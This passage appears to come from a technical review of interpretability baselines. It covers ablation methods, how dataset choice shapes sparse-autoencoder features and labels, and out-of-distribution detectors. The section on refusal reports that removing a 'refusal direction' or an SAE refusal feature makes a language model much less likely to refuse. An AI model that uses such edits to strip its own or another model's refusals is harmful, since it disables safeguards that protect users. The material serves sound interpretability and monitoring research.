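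This comparison favours counterfactual ablation, because the benchmark replaced everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations. Mueller and colleagues also computed the optimal constants in advance to save time, instead of fitting them together with each circuit. In their fairer test, on a model trained to contain a known circuit, the AUROC for picking out the true edges was 0.78 with mean ablation, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with counterfactual ablation. The large advantage of counterfactual ablation had disappeared, but optimal ablation was still no better than mean ablation.

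Few researchers seem to have adopted optimal ablation. Li and Subramani list it as an alternative to zero ablation but repeat their experiments only with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when language models learn to reason, uses zero ablation and leaves optimal ablation to future work. One obstacle is the computation needed to fit a separate constant for every ablated component, which Mueller and colleagues found impractical for larger models.

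### The induction feature in Gemma

A case from May 2026 shows how much can depend on the choice between zero and the mean. An independent researcher studied induction in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In induction, a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when it sees "A" again. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations after layer 12. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features, in this case 100 out of 16,384.

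The researcher then ran the model on 2,000 sequences with a repeated token and picked the feature whose activation differed most from that on matched controls. In ordinary text, it is active on repeated words, such as the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." To find out which attention head drives it, the researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and recorded the change in the feature's activation:

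| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggested a simple circuit in which head 3 drives the feature, and the researcher had half-drafted a report saying so. Mean ablation didn't support that circuit, because replacing head 3's output with its average slightly raised the feature's activation. Some results were the same with both methods, such as the roughly 30% drop in a different feature, active in parallel phrasing, when head 6 was ablated.

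According to the researcher, the model reacts unpredictably because head 3 never outputs exactly zero in normal use. This is plausible, but the mean has a problem too, because it came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition in much the same way in all of them, its average output still carries part of that signal. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts without a repeated name. Averaging over sequences without a repetition would help show whether head 3 matters.

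The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run, although the overall pattern held for three separately trained autoencoders. The researcher didn't try resample ablation or test the heads on natural text. Several heads may each contribute a little, or any one of several backup heads may be enough to activate the feature. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the others couldn't have reacted to the loss of head 3, but they could already have carried the same information.

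Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale for comparing such interventions. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint of a component's activations on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original, then replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

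The original activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the partner's activation has a dose of −1. For the head that outputs 11 on one prompt and 9 on its partner, zero ablation is a dose of −10. When the prompts swap roles, it is a dose of +10, which exaggerates the evidence for the right answer. The dose of an optimal constant would also vary across prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judge whether statements are true. They varied the dose to the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict, and measured the effect on 81 later neurons and other directions in activation space. For 68 of these, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with doses between −1 and 1, and 52 of the 68 worked against the main neurons' signal. This opposition was present before any ablation, so removing the signal also removes the opposition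 to it, which can look as if backups had switched on. Seven of the ten heads they tested in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit fitted the same linear pattern, and all seven were opponents. If the part of Gemma's layer 12 after the attention heads contains similar opponents, the change in the induction feature would combine the loss of head 3's signal with the opponents' response to that loss.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

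Even with a good replacement value, ablating everything outside a circuit at once can hide important components. Suppose one component adds 5 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 5. Ablating either one alone changes the logit by 5, but ablating both leaves it unchanged, so a circuit can omit both and still look faithful. In a large model, a search for small circuits can omit many components that cancel out in this way.

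A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* therefore proposed an adversarial test, in which the researcher selects the components to keep and an optimisation procedure searches the others for the subset whose ablation raises the loss the most. A faithful circuit should still perform well when that subset is ablated, not just when all the other components are.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a model's weights. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token. They trained the parts so that the output would stay nearly the same when an adversary fully or partly removed any combination of the parts not needed at that token.

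The result held only when the adversarial search was short. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of these parts therefore still change the output drastically.

Requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because an adversary can also break a good explanation by combining many tiny, random effects. The commenter suggested making the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't tailor them to each one. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in their test, but they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

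They also point out that working with weights avoids having to choose a baseline activation, but removing a part still means scaling its weights down to zero, which is also a baseline. If one part of the weights produced the constant 10 in the earlier head's output, removing it would disrupt the model on every prompt, so the method would always rate that part as important. Optimal ablation would give the constant an importance of zero.

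## Labelling neurons and features from a chosen dataset

Researchers name most neurons and SAE features by running a dataset through the model, collecting the examples that activate each one most strongly and describing what those examples have in common. The researcher who studied Gemma checked an induction feature in a similar way, by looking at ordinary text that activates it. The dataset is the baseline because it determines which examples can turn up and which activations count as strong or rare.

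### Strong and rare activations

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They illustrated each feature with examples from the 20 inputs in the SAE's dataset that activated it most. For one feature, nearly all of the strongest activations were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling it the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

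Twenty examples can be a tiny share of a feature's activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens if they reappeared when researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, and 0.18% if they didn't. At 0.44%, a feature is active on 44,000 of every 10 million tokens, so the top 20 are fewer than one in 2,000 of its activations.

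Newer labelling methods also sample weaker activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) takes examples from each tenth of a feature's activations, from the weakest to the strongest. These examples represent the feature's activations more fairly, but the tenths still depend on the dataset, which here is a collection of medical text. An activation of 6 could be in the top tenth there and the bottom tenth in Wikipedia articles.

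Whether a feature counts as rare or "dead" also depends on the dataset. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, which was true of about 65% of the 34 million features in their largest SAE. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 5% of one SAE's features were never active on a sample of web text, compared with 1% on the Pile, a public text collection closer to that SAE's training data.

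### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) tested how far a neuron's label depends on the dataset. The researchers ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on sentences from four datasets: two built around questions, one from Wikipedia and one from books. For each dataset, annotators then looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated a given neuron.

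A neuron could appear to encode a single, simple concept in one dataset, while its top-activating sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. Someone who used only one dataset could therefore have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on song titles, 3 on dates and 0 on everything else. In a dataset with plenty of both, the sentences that activate it most all contain song titles. In court records, which seldom mention songs, they all contain dates. A label based on either set of sentences describes only part of what the neuron responds to.

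Bolukbasi and colleagues identified three causes of the illusion. First, each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to resemble one another even if the direction as a whole has no single meaning. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The illusion also appeared for combinations of neurons, which is relevant to SAEs because their features are also directions in activation space.

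SAEs have reduced the problem but not removed it. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that explanations of features can still be too broad. For example, one feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covers every use of "stop" gets a high score because the scoring method mostly rewards covering the cases where the feature is active.

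Labels can also be too narrow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied features of Gemma-2-2B on Neuronpedia, a website that shows examples of what activates them. The examples come from about 4.7 million tokens of the Pile. For one feature, most of the 45 examples centred on the English word "the". When Liu and colleagues tried nearly all of the model's 256,000 tokens one at a time, 22 activated the feature, and none of these appeared in the examples. They included "InThe" and the Italian "nella" ("in the"), along with related forms in other languages.

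The most specific label tested for this feature was Italian words such as "nel" and "nella". The label got a perfect score because sentences written to fit it activated the feature and near misses did not. But the strongest reported activation was for "InThe", which the label leaves out, and a test built from the label can't reveal activations on text that nobody thought to include.

Single tokens are also a narrow reference. Another feature was inactive for every token on its own, but 39 tokens, including "flawless" and "soundness", activated it when they followed "Despite". Across 100 features, the average label score after refinement was 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples and 88.5% for those that started from single tokens.

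Testing a label on fresh examples from the same dataset doesn't solve the problem either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes and tests labels on separate sets of Wikipedia articles of about 500,000 tokens each. This catches labels that fit only a handful of examples. But if something that activates a feature is rare in Wikipedia, both sets will probably lack it.

### Refusal in chats and web text

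The choice of dataset also affects which features an SAE learns. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small language model. One used text from the Pile and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

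Each SAE was better at reconstructing activations on its own kind of data:

| SAE's training data | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The gap was much larger for refusal. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in language models by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model much less likely to refuse. When Kissane and colleagues reconstructed the direction from each SAE's features, it took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to beat a single feature from the chat SAE.

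The chat SAE's most important feature for this task was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's most important feature was often active at the end of the assistant's replies and had no obvious connection with refusal. The Pile SAE also had a feature more closely aligned with the refusal direction, but it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb". Removing it prevented refusals less effectively than removing the chat SAE's best feature.

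These differences follow from how SAEs learn. Training minimises the average reconstruction error over the dataset while penalising the use of many features at once. Because the number of features is limited, training favours common concepts, which reduce the average error more than rare ones. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A refusal feature would reduce the error by 5 units on one in 100,000 web tokens, an average of 0.00005 per token. A feature for common web formatting would reduce it by only 1 unit, but on one in 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.001. Training on web text would therefore favour the formatting feature, which reduces the average error 20 times as much. If refusals account for one in 100 tokens in chats, the refusal feature reduces the average error there by 0.05 per token, so training on chats would strongly favour it.

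Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of working features. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE, which had about 12 million working features. If the same rule held for Kissane and colleagues' much smaller SAEs, a concept would need to appear about once in 33,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a feature. Harmful instructions could well be rarer than that in the Pile.

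Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset, and chance can have a large effect on which features an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 features that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. However, the older type of SAE that Kissane and colleagues used tends to be more stable. They also trained another pair on Qwen's base model, the version before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so in this case the text mattered more than which version of the model the activations came from. The evidence covers only one small model family and one behaviour.

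### Enrichment depends on the comparison

Once features have labels, researchers can use them to describe a text or a collection of texts. A feature's enrichment is how often it is active in the target text divided by how often it is active in a reference dataset:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose a feature for legal language is active on one in 1,000 tokens of web text and one in 10 tokens of legal text. For a typical contract, the enrichment depends on the reference:

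| Reference | Share of tokens with the feature active | Enrichment in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.1% | 100 |
| 99% web text, 1% legal text | 0.199% | About 50 |
| Half web text, half legal text | 5.05% | About 2 |
| Other contracts | 10% | 1 |

Comparing the document with web text correctly shows that it is legal, and comparing it with other contracts correctly shows that it is not unusual, at least for this feature. The second row shows why a reference needs a precise description, since adding just 1% legal text to the web sample halves the enrichment.

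The enrichment also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens and one counts the documents in which the feature is active at least once. If activations were independent, 63% of web documents and practically all contracts would qualify, and the enrichment would fall from 100 to about 1.6. The fall would be smaller in practice because real activations cluster in particular documents.

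*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports how often features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, are active on groups of tokens found by another interpretability method and on a baseline of random groups. One feature was active on 90% of a group and 0.2% of the baseline, a 450-fold enrichment. Another was active on 93.3% of its group and 4.3% of the baseline, a 22-fold enrichment. Ranking the two by frequency within the group instead of by enrichment would reverse their order.

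### Comparing chatbots by their features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used feature frequencies to compare how language models write. They gave the same 1,000 chat prompts to Grok-4 and nine other leading models, then fed all the responses to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used an SAE with 65,536 features to identify which features each response activated. For each feature, they took the share of Grok-4's responses that activated it and subtracted the highest share among the other nine models.

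They wrote new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model summarised these into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checked every response for each proposed trait, so the final numbers didn't depend on the SAE's labels being right. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the prompt 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Across their comparisons, finding differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as the SAE method.

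Giving every model the same prompts makes the other models' responses a good reference, because differences in topic largely cancel out. Subtracting the highest share among the other models also suits a search for traits unique to Grok-4. Suppose a feature is active in 50% of Grok-4's responses, 45% of one rival's and 10% of each of the other eight models'. Grok-4's share is then 5 points above the highest share but 36 points above the average. Subtracting the average is better for finding how Grok-4 differs from a typical chatbot.

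Subtracting shares also favours common traits over rare ones. A rise from 40% to 60% is a difference of 20 points but only a 1.5-fold enrichment, while a rise from 0.1% to 10% is a 100-fold enrichment but a difference of 9.9 points. A strange habit that appears in a few responses could therefore easily miss the top 200.

The method can find only differences that the SAE has features for. This SAE was trained on the same chat collection as Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE, and it was better at finding texts with a requested property when the texts resembled that data. Jiang and colleagues had labels for only 61,521 of its features, possibly because the company that made the SAE had removed many harmful ones. The method might therefore miss a difference in harmful content.

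Short labels can also hide differences between features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 hand-labelled features. These features shared only 235 distinct labels, and 101 of them were labelled "plural nouns", although notes on some of those specified algebra or scientific text. If "plural nouns" came up as the main difference between two datasets, it would be worth looking at examples before drawing any conclusion.

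### Narrow datasets for narrow questions

Dataset dependence is useful when the question is about one kind of text. A lawyer looking for an unusual clause should compare a contract with other contracts, because comparing it with web text would mostly pick out ordinary legal language. Similarly, Kissane and colleagues recommend training an SAE on data from the relevant domain when a general one fails on a safety task.

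O'Neill and colleagues make the broadest case for this approach. They trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in activations. They included features for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the Gemma Scope features active on medical text included ones for the word "often" and forms of the verb "get".

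Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since Kissane and colleagues' SAEs also did better on the kind of text they had trained on. Labels for the general features were about as accurate as labels for the medical ones, with most scores in both lists above 0.9. The medical features are more useful to a doctor because of what they represent. But about 94% of the "medical text" consisted of questions from medical entrance exams, so the SAEs may have learned less about the language of hospital notes.

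Training an SAE on narrow data can also lower its recall. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests how well SAEs separate the different meanings of a word. SAEs trained on general web text had higher recall, while those trained on the same kind of data as the test had higher precision. An SAE trained on an extremely narrow dataset may use its spare features for niche combinations of the few concepts available, which makes each feature harder to interpret.

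A feature that works in one domain may not work in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looks for features that indicate whether a question is answerable, and finds that they perform inconsistently on other datasets. Someone who wants to monitor a coding assistant with the chat SAE's refusal feature should first check what activates it in code. The same applies to detectors that flag unusual combinations of features, because a feature that is rare in chats may be common in code.

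## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with one reference or two

A detector that flags rare inputs assumes that strange inputs have a low density under the reference distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a counterexample. They trained Glow, a generative model that assigns a density to any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow then assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to new photographs from CIFAR-10.

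The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.464 for the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in density. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't help.

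Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the spread of pixel values. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less. Greying images, which also reduces their variance, raised their density. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density.

A Gaussian behaves the same way. Suppose the reference has 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second dataset has the same means but a variance of 0.8. A point's log density is a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre. The squared distance averages 3,072 in the reference and about 2,458 in the second dataset, so the second dataset's log density is about 307 higher on average. Within either dataset, the log density typically varies by 40 or less. Almost every point in the second dataset therefore looks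 more normal than almost every point in the reference.

One remedy is to keep the single reference but also flag points with unusually high density, which would catch the second dataset. Li and colleagues, whose detector failed to tell dogs from cats, object that there are many ways to define a typical point. The exact centre of this Gaussian is extremely unusual if points are judged by their distance from the centre, but ordinary if they are judged by the average of their coordinates.

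### Dividing by a background model

Another remedy is to add a second reference. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this approach in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) for classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA fragments. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier needs to recognise sequences from outside its training data.

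Ren et al. (2019) trained a generative model on 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Flagging sequences with a low likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be similar in known and unknown bacteria.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat each input as a background part $x_B$, which reflects general statistics such as the share of G and C, and a semantic part $x_S$, which holds patterns specific to the normal data. They assume that the two parts are independent, so $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They then train a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ with the same architecture as the main model $p_\theta$, but on noisy copies of the training data. In most experiments, replacing 10% to 20% of the letters at random worked well. The noise destroys specific patterns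 while leaving much of the background intact. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

The approximation holds if both models give the background part the same likelihood, because it then cancels. Here is an invented example with two sequences:

| Log-likelihood | Known bacterium | Unknown bacterium |
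|---|---|---|
| Main model, background part | −300 | −270 |
| Main model, semantic part | −40 | −60 |
| Main model, total | −340 | −330 |
| Background model, total | −360 | −330 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 20 | 0 |

The unknown bacterium has the higher likelihood under the main model because of its background. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood reverses the order. The real tests showed large improvements in AUROC:

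| Normal data | Out-of-distribution data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

For clothing and digits, the likelihood had mostly measured the number of empty pixels, with a correlation of 0.85.

The method needs a good background model, and the normal data alone don't determine one. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other out-of-distribution data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they found that simulated anomalies could also work. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects to the extra settings and to the requirement that both models capture the background equally well. It proposes correcting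 for input complexity instead, which needs no second model. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, also considers the problem only partly solved, because users must discover the background statistics of their own data.

The correction can also make detection worse. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the correction widens the average gap between normal and strange inputs only if the background model gives the strange inputs a higher average log-likelihood. In the example, the background model gives the unknown bacterium a log-likelihood 30 higher than the known one, which turns a gap of 10 in the wrong direction into a gap of 20 in the right one. If the known bacterium's had been 30 higher instead, the gap in the wrong direction would have grown to 40.

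### Subtracting the distance to all the data

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied the same idea to a network's activations. The usual Mahalanobis detector for classifiers computes a mean activation $\mu_k$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the variation within classes. It scores an input by its squared distance to the nearest class mean. The relative version subtracts the squared distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the training data, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

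$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The anomaly score is the smallest value over the classes. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, it is a likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, one for the best-matching class and one for all the data.

Suppose two equally common classes have means $(-5, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. Over all the data, the first coordinate has a variance of 26 and the second still has a variance of 1. Three points then get these scores:

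| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to all data | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.24 | 6.01 |
| (5, 3) | 9 | 9.96 | −0.96 |
| (5, 30) | 900 | 900.96 | −0.96 |

The point $(2.5, 0)$ lies between the classes, where there are few training examples. The point $(5, 3)$ clearly belongs to one class but has an unusual second coordinate, and that coordinate doesn't help tell the classes apart. The plain distance ranks $(5, 3)$ as more unusual, while the relative score ranks $(2.5, 0)$ as more unusual. The last row shows a drawback of the relative score. It cancels everything unusual about the second coordinate, so it rates $(5, 30)$ as just as normal as $(5, 3)$.

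Ren and colleagues designed the method for near out-of-distribution inputs, which resemble the normal data. An example is CIFAR-10 photographs given to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories differ from CIFAR-10's. In that test, only the 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets, but there were so many other directions that they dominated the total distance. Subtracting the second distance nearly eliminated their contribution.

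They also tested BERT, the language model from the previous section, on CLINC, a benchmark for recognising requests whose intent is not in a known list. The AUROCs below include results with BERT as it came from pre-training and after further training on the known intents:

| Test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Known against later-discovered bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 |
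| CLINC, pre-trained BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC, BERT after further training | 0.979 | 0.976 |

The second reference raised the AUROC on BERT's original activations by 0.165, but gave no benefit after further training on the task. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training had already removed most of the irrelevant variation. The advantage therefore depends on the network as well as the data. A relative distance also did poorly when Johnston and colleagues tried it on their "quirky" language models.

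### The reference hidden in a density

Even a detector that uses only one density has a second reference, which is implicit in its choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh object that density depends on this choice. For example, if a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $p(x) = 2x$, the points 0.1 and 0.9 have densities of 0.2 and 1.8, so 0.1 looks nine times as unusual. If we record the same quantity as $y = x^2$, the chance that $y$ is below some value $t$ is the chance that $x$ is below $\sqrt{t}$, which is $t$. Every value of $y$ therefore has density 1, and neither point looks unusual.

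Le Lan and Dinh cite an older interpretation of density scoring as a ratio of the density to a uniform background distribution. The background is uniform in whichever variable the density is defined over, $x$ or $y$.

Stating the background explicitly removes the ambiguity. If it is uniform in $x$, its density in terms of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt{y})$:

| Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ | Data density in $y$ | Background density in $y$ | Ratio |
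|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The ratios are the same as in the original coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. They also construct an image in which about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades close to black. A person would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the dark shades are spread over 1,000 times as much volume in colour space as white is, so black and white have the same density. A density detector instead flags a slightly lighter dark grey.

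The choice of categories can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If it has equal numbers of dogs and cats, and the breeds within each species are equally common, a model of breeds gives any dog 1/100 the probability of any cat. Dogs then look more unusual than cats, even though a model of species would give both the same probability.

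The objection still partly applies to the relative Mahalanobis distance. A ratio of densities stays the same only if both densities carry over exactly to the new coordinates. In practice, researchers fit new Gaussians at each layer. After a nonlinear layer, the new Gaussians are not the old ones expressed in new coordinates, so the distance still depends on the choice of layer.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

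In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors have a deeper problem than a poor choice of score. A distance-based detector measures whether an input's activations are far from those in training. A confidence-based detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that are proportional to

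$$\frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the normal data and $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})$ is the density of the out-of-distribution data. Knowing $p(x)$ perfectly is not enough to calculate this ratio.

In their one-dimensional example, the normal data have mean 0, the out-of-distribution data have mean 2, and both are Gaussian with variance 1. Flagging points with a low normal density gives an AUROC of only 0.86, because it also flags large negative values. The ratio of the out-of-distribution density to the normal density rises steadily with $x$, and using it as the score gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the anomalies instead have mean −2, the density score still has an AUROC of 0.86, but the AUROC of the original ratio falls to 0.08. A second reference improves detection when it describes the anomalies well, but a poor one can make detection worse than using the normal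 density alone.

Li and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They first trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of normal and out-of-distribution images, using labelled examples of both, which an ordinary detector does not have. Even then, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder datasets. For the largest network they tested, the error (1 minus the AUROC) was still over 5%.

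They also used out-of-distribution examples to choose the most useful directions in activation space for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one out-of-distribution dataset gave worse results on others, so selecting them requires knowing what kind of anomaly to expect. Relative Mahalanobis distance reduces the weight of some irrelevant directions using normal data alone. It improved detection with ResNets, but made little difference or worsened detection with vision transformers.

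Confidence was no better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the out-of-distribution ones. In a test with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, at least 95% of inputs from a dataset of image captions passed as normal.

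Li and colleagues considered adding an "anything else" category to the classifier. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as out of distribution, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The examples have to resemble the anomalies that will turn up, which is also the difficulty in choosing a background model.

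The argument that normal data can't determine what counts as an anomaly is sound, but it doesn't make existing detectors useless. Li and colleagues accept that some get reasonable results on benchmarks, and that training on many categories generally helps. Their estimate of unavoidable error isn't a strict limit for the whole network, because a linear classifier may miss differences that a more flexible one would find, and their tests used activations near the output, where a network may have lost information that earlier layers still held.

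### A reference for each class

Several methods from 2026 compare an input with a profile of the class that the network assigns to it. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE on a vision transformer's summary activation for each ImageNet photograph. They averaged the SAE features over each class's training images. The strongest features hardly overlapped between classes, except for similar classes such as different breeds of cat.

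When the network wrongly classified an out-of-distribution image as, say, a plant pot, the image did activate the plant-pot features, but more weakly and evenly than real plant pots did. Oh and colleagues turn this difference into a score. They take the top features in the class profile and divide each activation by their total, for both the profile and the image. If $Q_i$ is feature $i$'s share in the profile and $P_i$ its share in the image, the score is

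$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

With three features, a profile of $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and an image with shares $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ give a score of 0.17. An image that activates every feature at half the usual strength has the same shares as the profile, so it scores zero. The score therefore doesn't measure overall activation strength, although weaker activation was one of the differences they had observed. With the same profiles, it still had a higher AUROC (0.873) than Euclidean distance (0.853) or cosine similarity (0.814).

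*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) also compares SAE features with the predicted class's average, but does so at several layers and averages the cosine similarities. Images of textures and artificially corrupted photographs stood out more in earlier layers, while some other datasets stood out most in the last one. This supports the suspicion that detectors limited to the last layer miss available information.

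This approach doesn't require sparse features. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) averages ordinary activations for each class at several layers, compares the input with every class, and keeps the best match. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) uses sparse features to intervene, adding the predicted class's features to the activation and measuring how much that class's score changes.

Both SAE papers test the same type of vision transformer on five of the same out-of-distribution datasets, so their results can be roughly compared. The last column of the table is the share of out-of-distribution images that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal images. The "++" methods are improved versions of the two Mahalanobis detectors, which Oh and colleagues tested in *Sparsity as a Key*.

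| Method | Average AUROC | Average share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.872 | 44.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.876 | 43.4% |
| Oh and colleagues | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 0.885 | 40.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | 0.889 | 38.8% |

The differences are small, and on these averages the improved Mahalanobis detectors beat the single-layer sparse profiles. Karmacharya and colleagues report a larger lead for their method over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 0.924 to 0.894, but their average includes three more datasets, of handwritten digits, clothing and COVID images. These images look so unlike ImageNet photographs that the method has an AUROC above 0.98 on each dataset.

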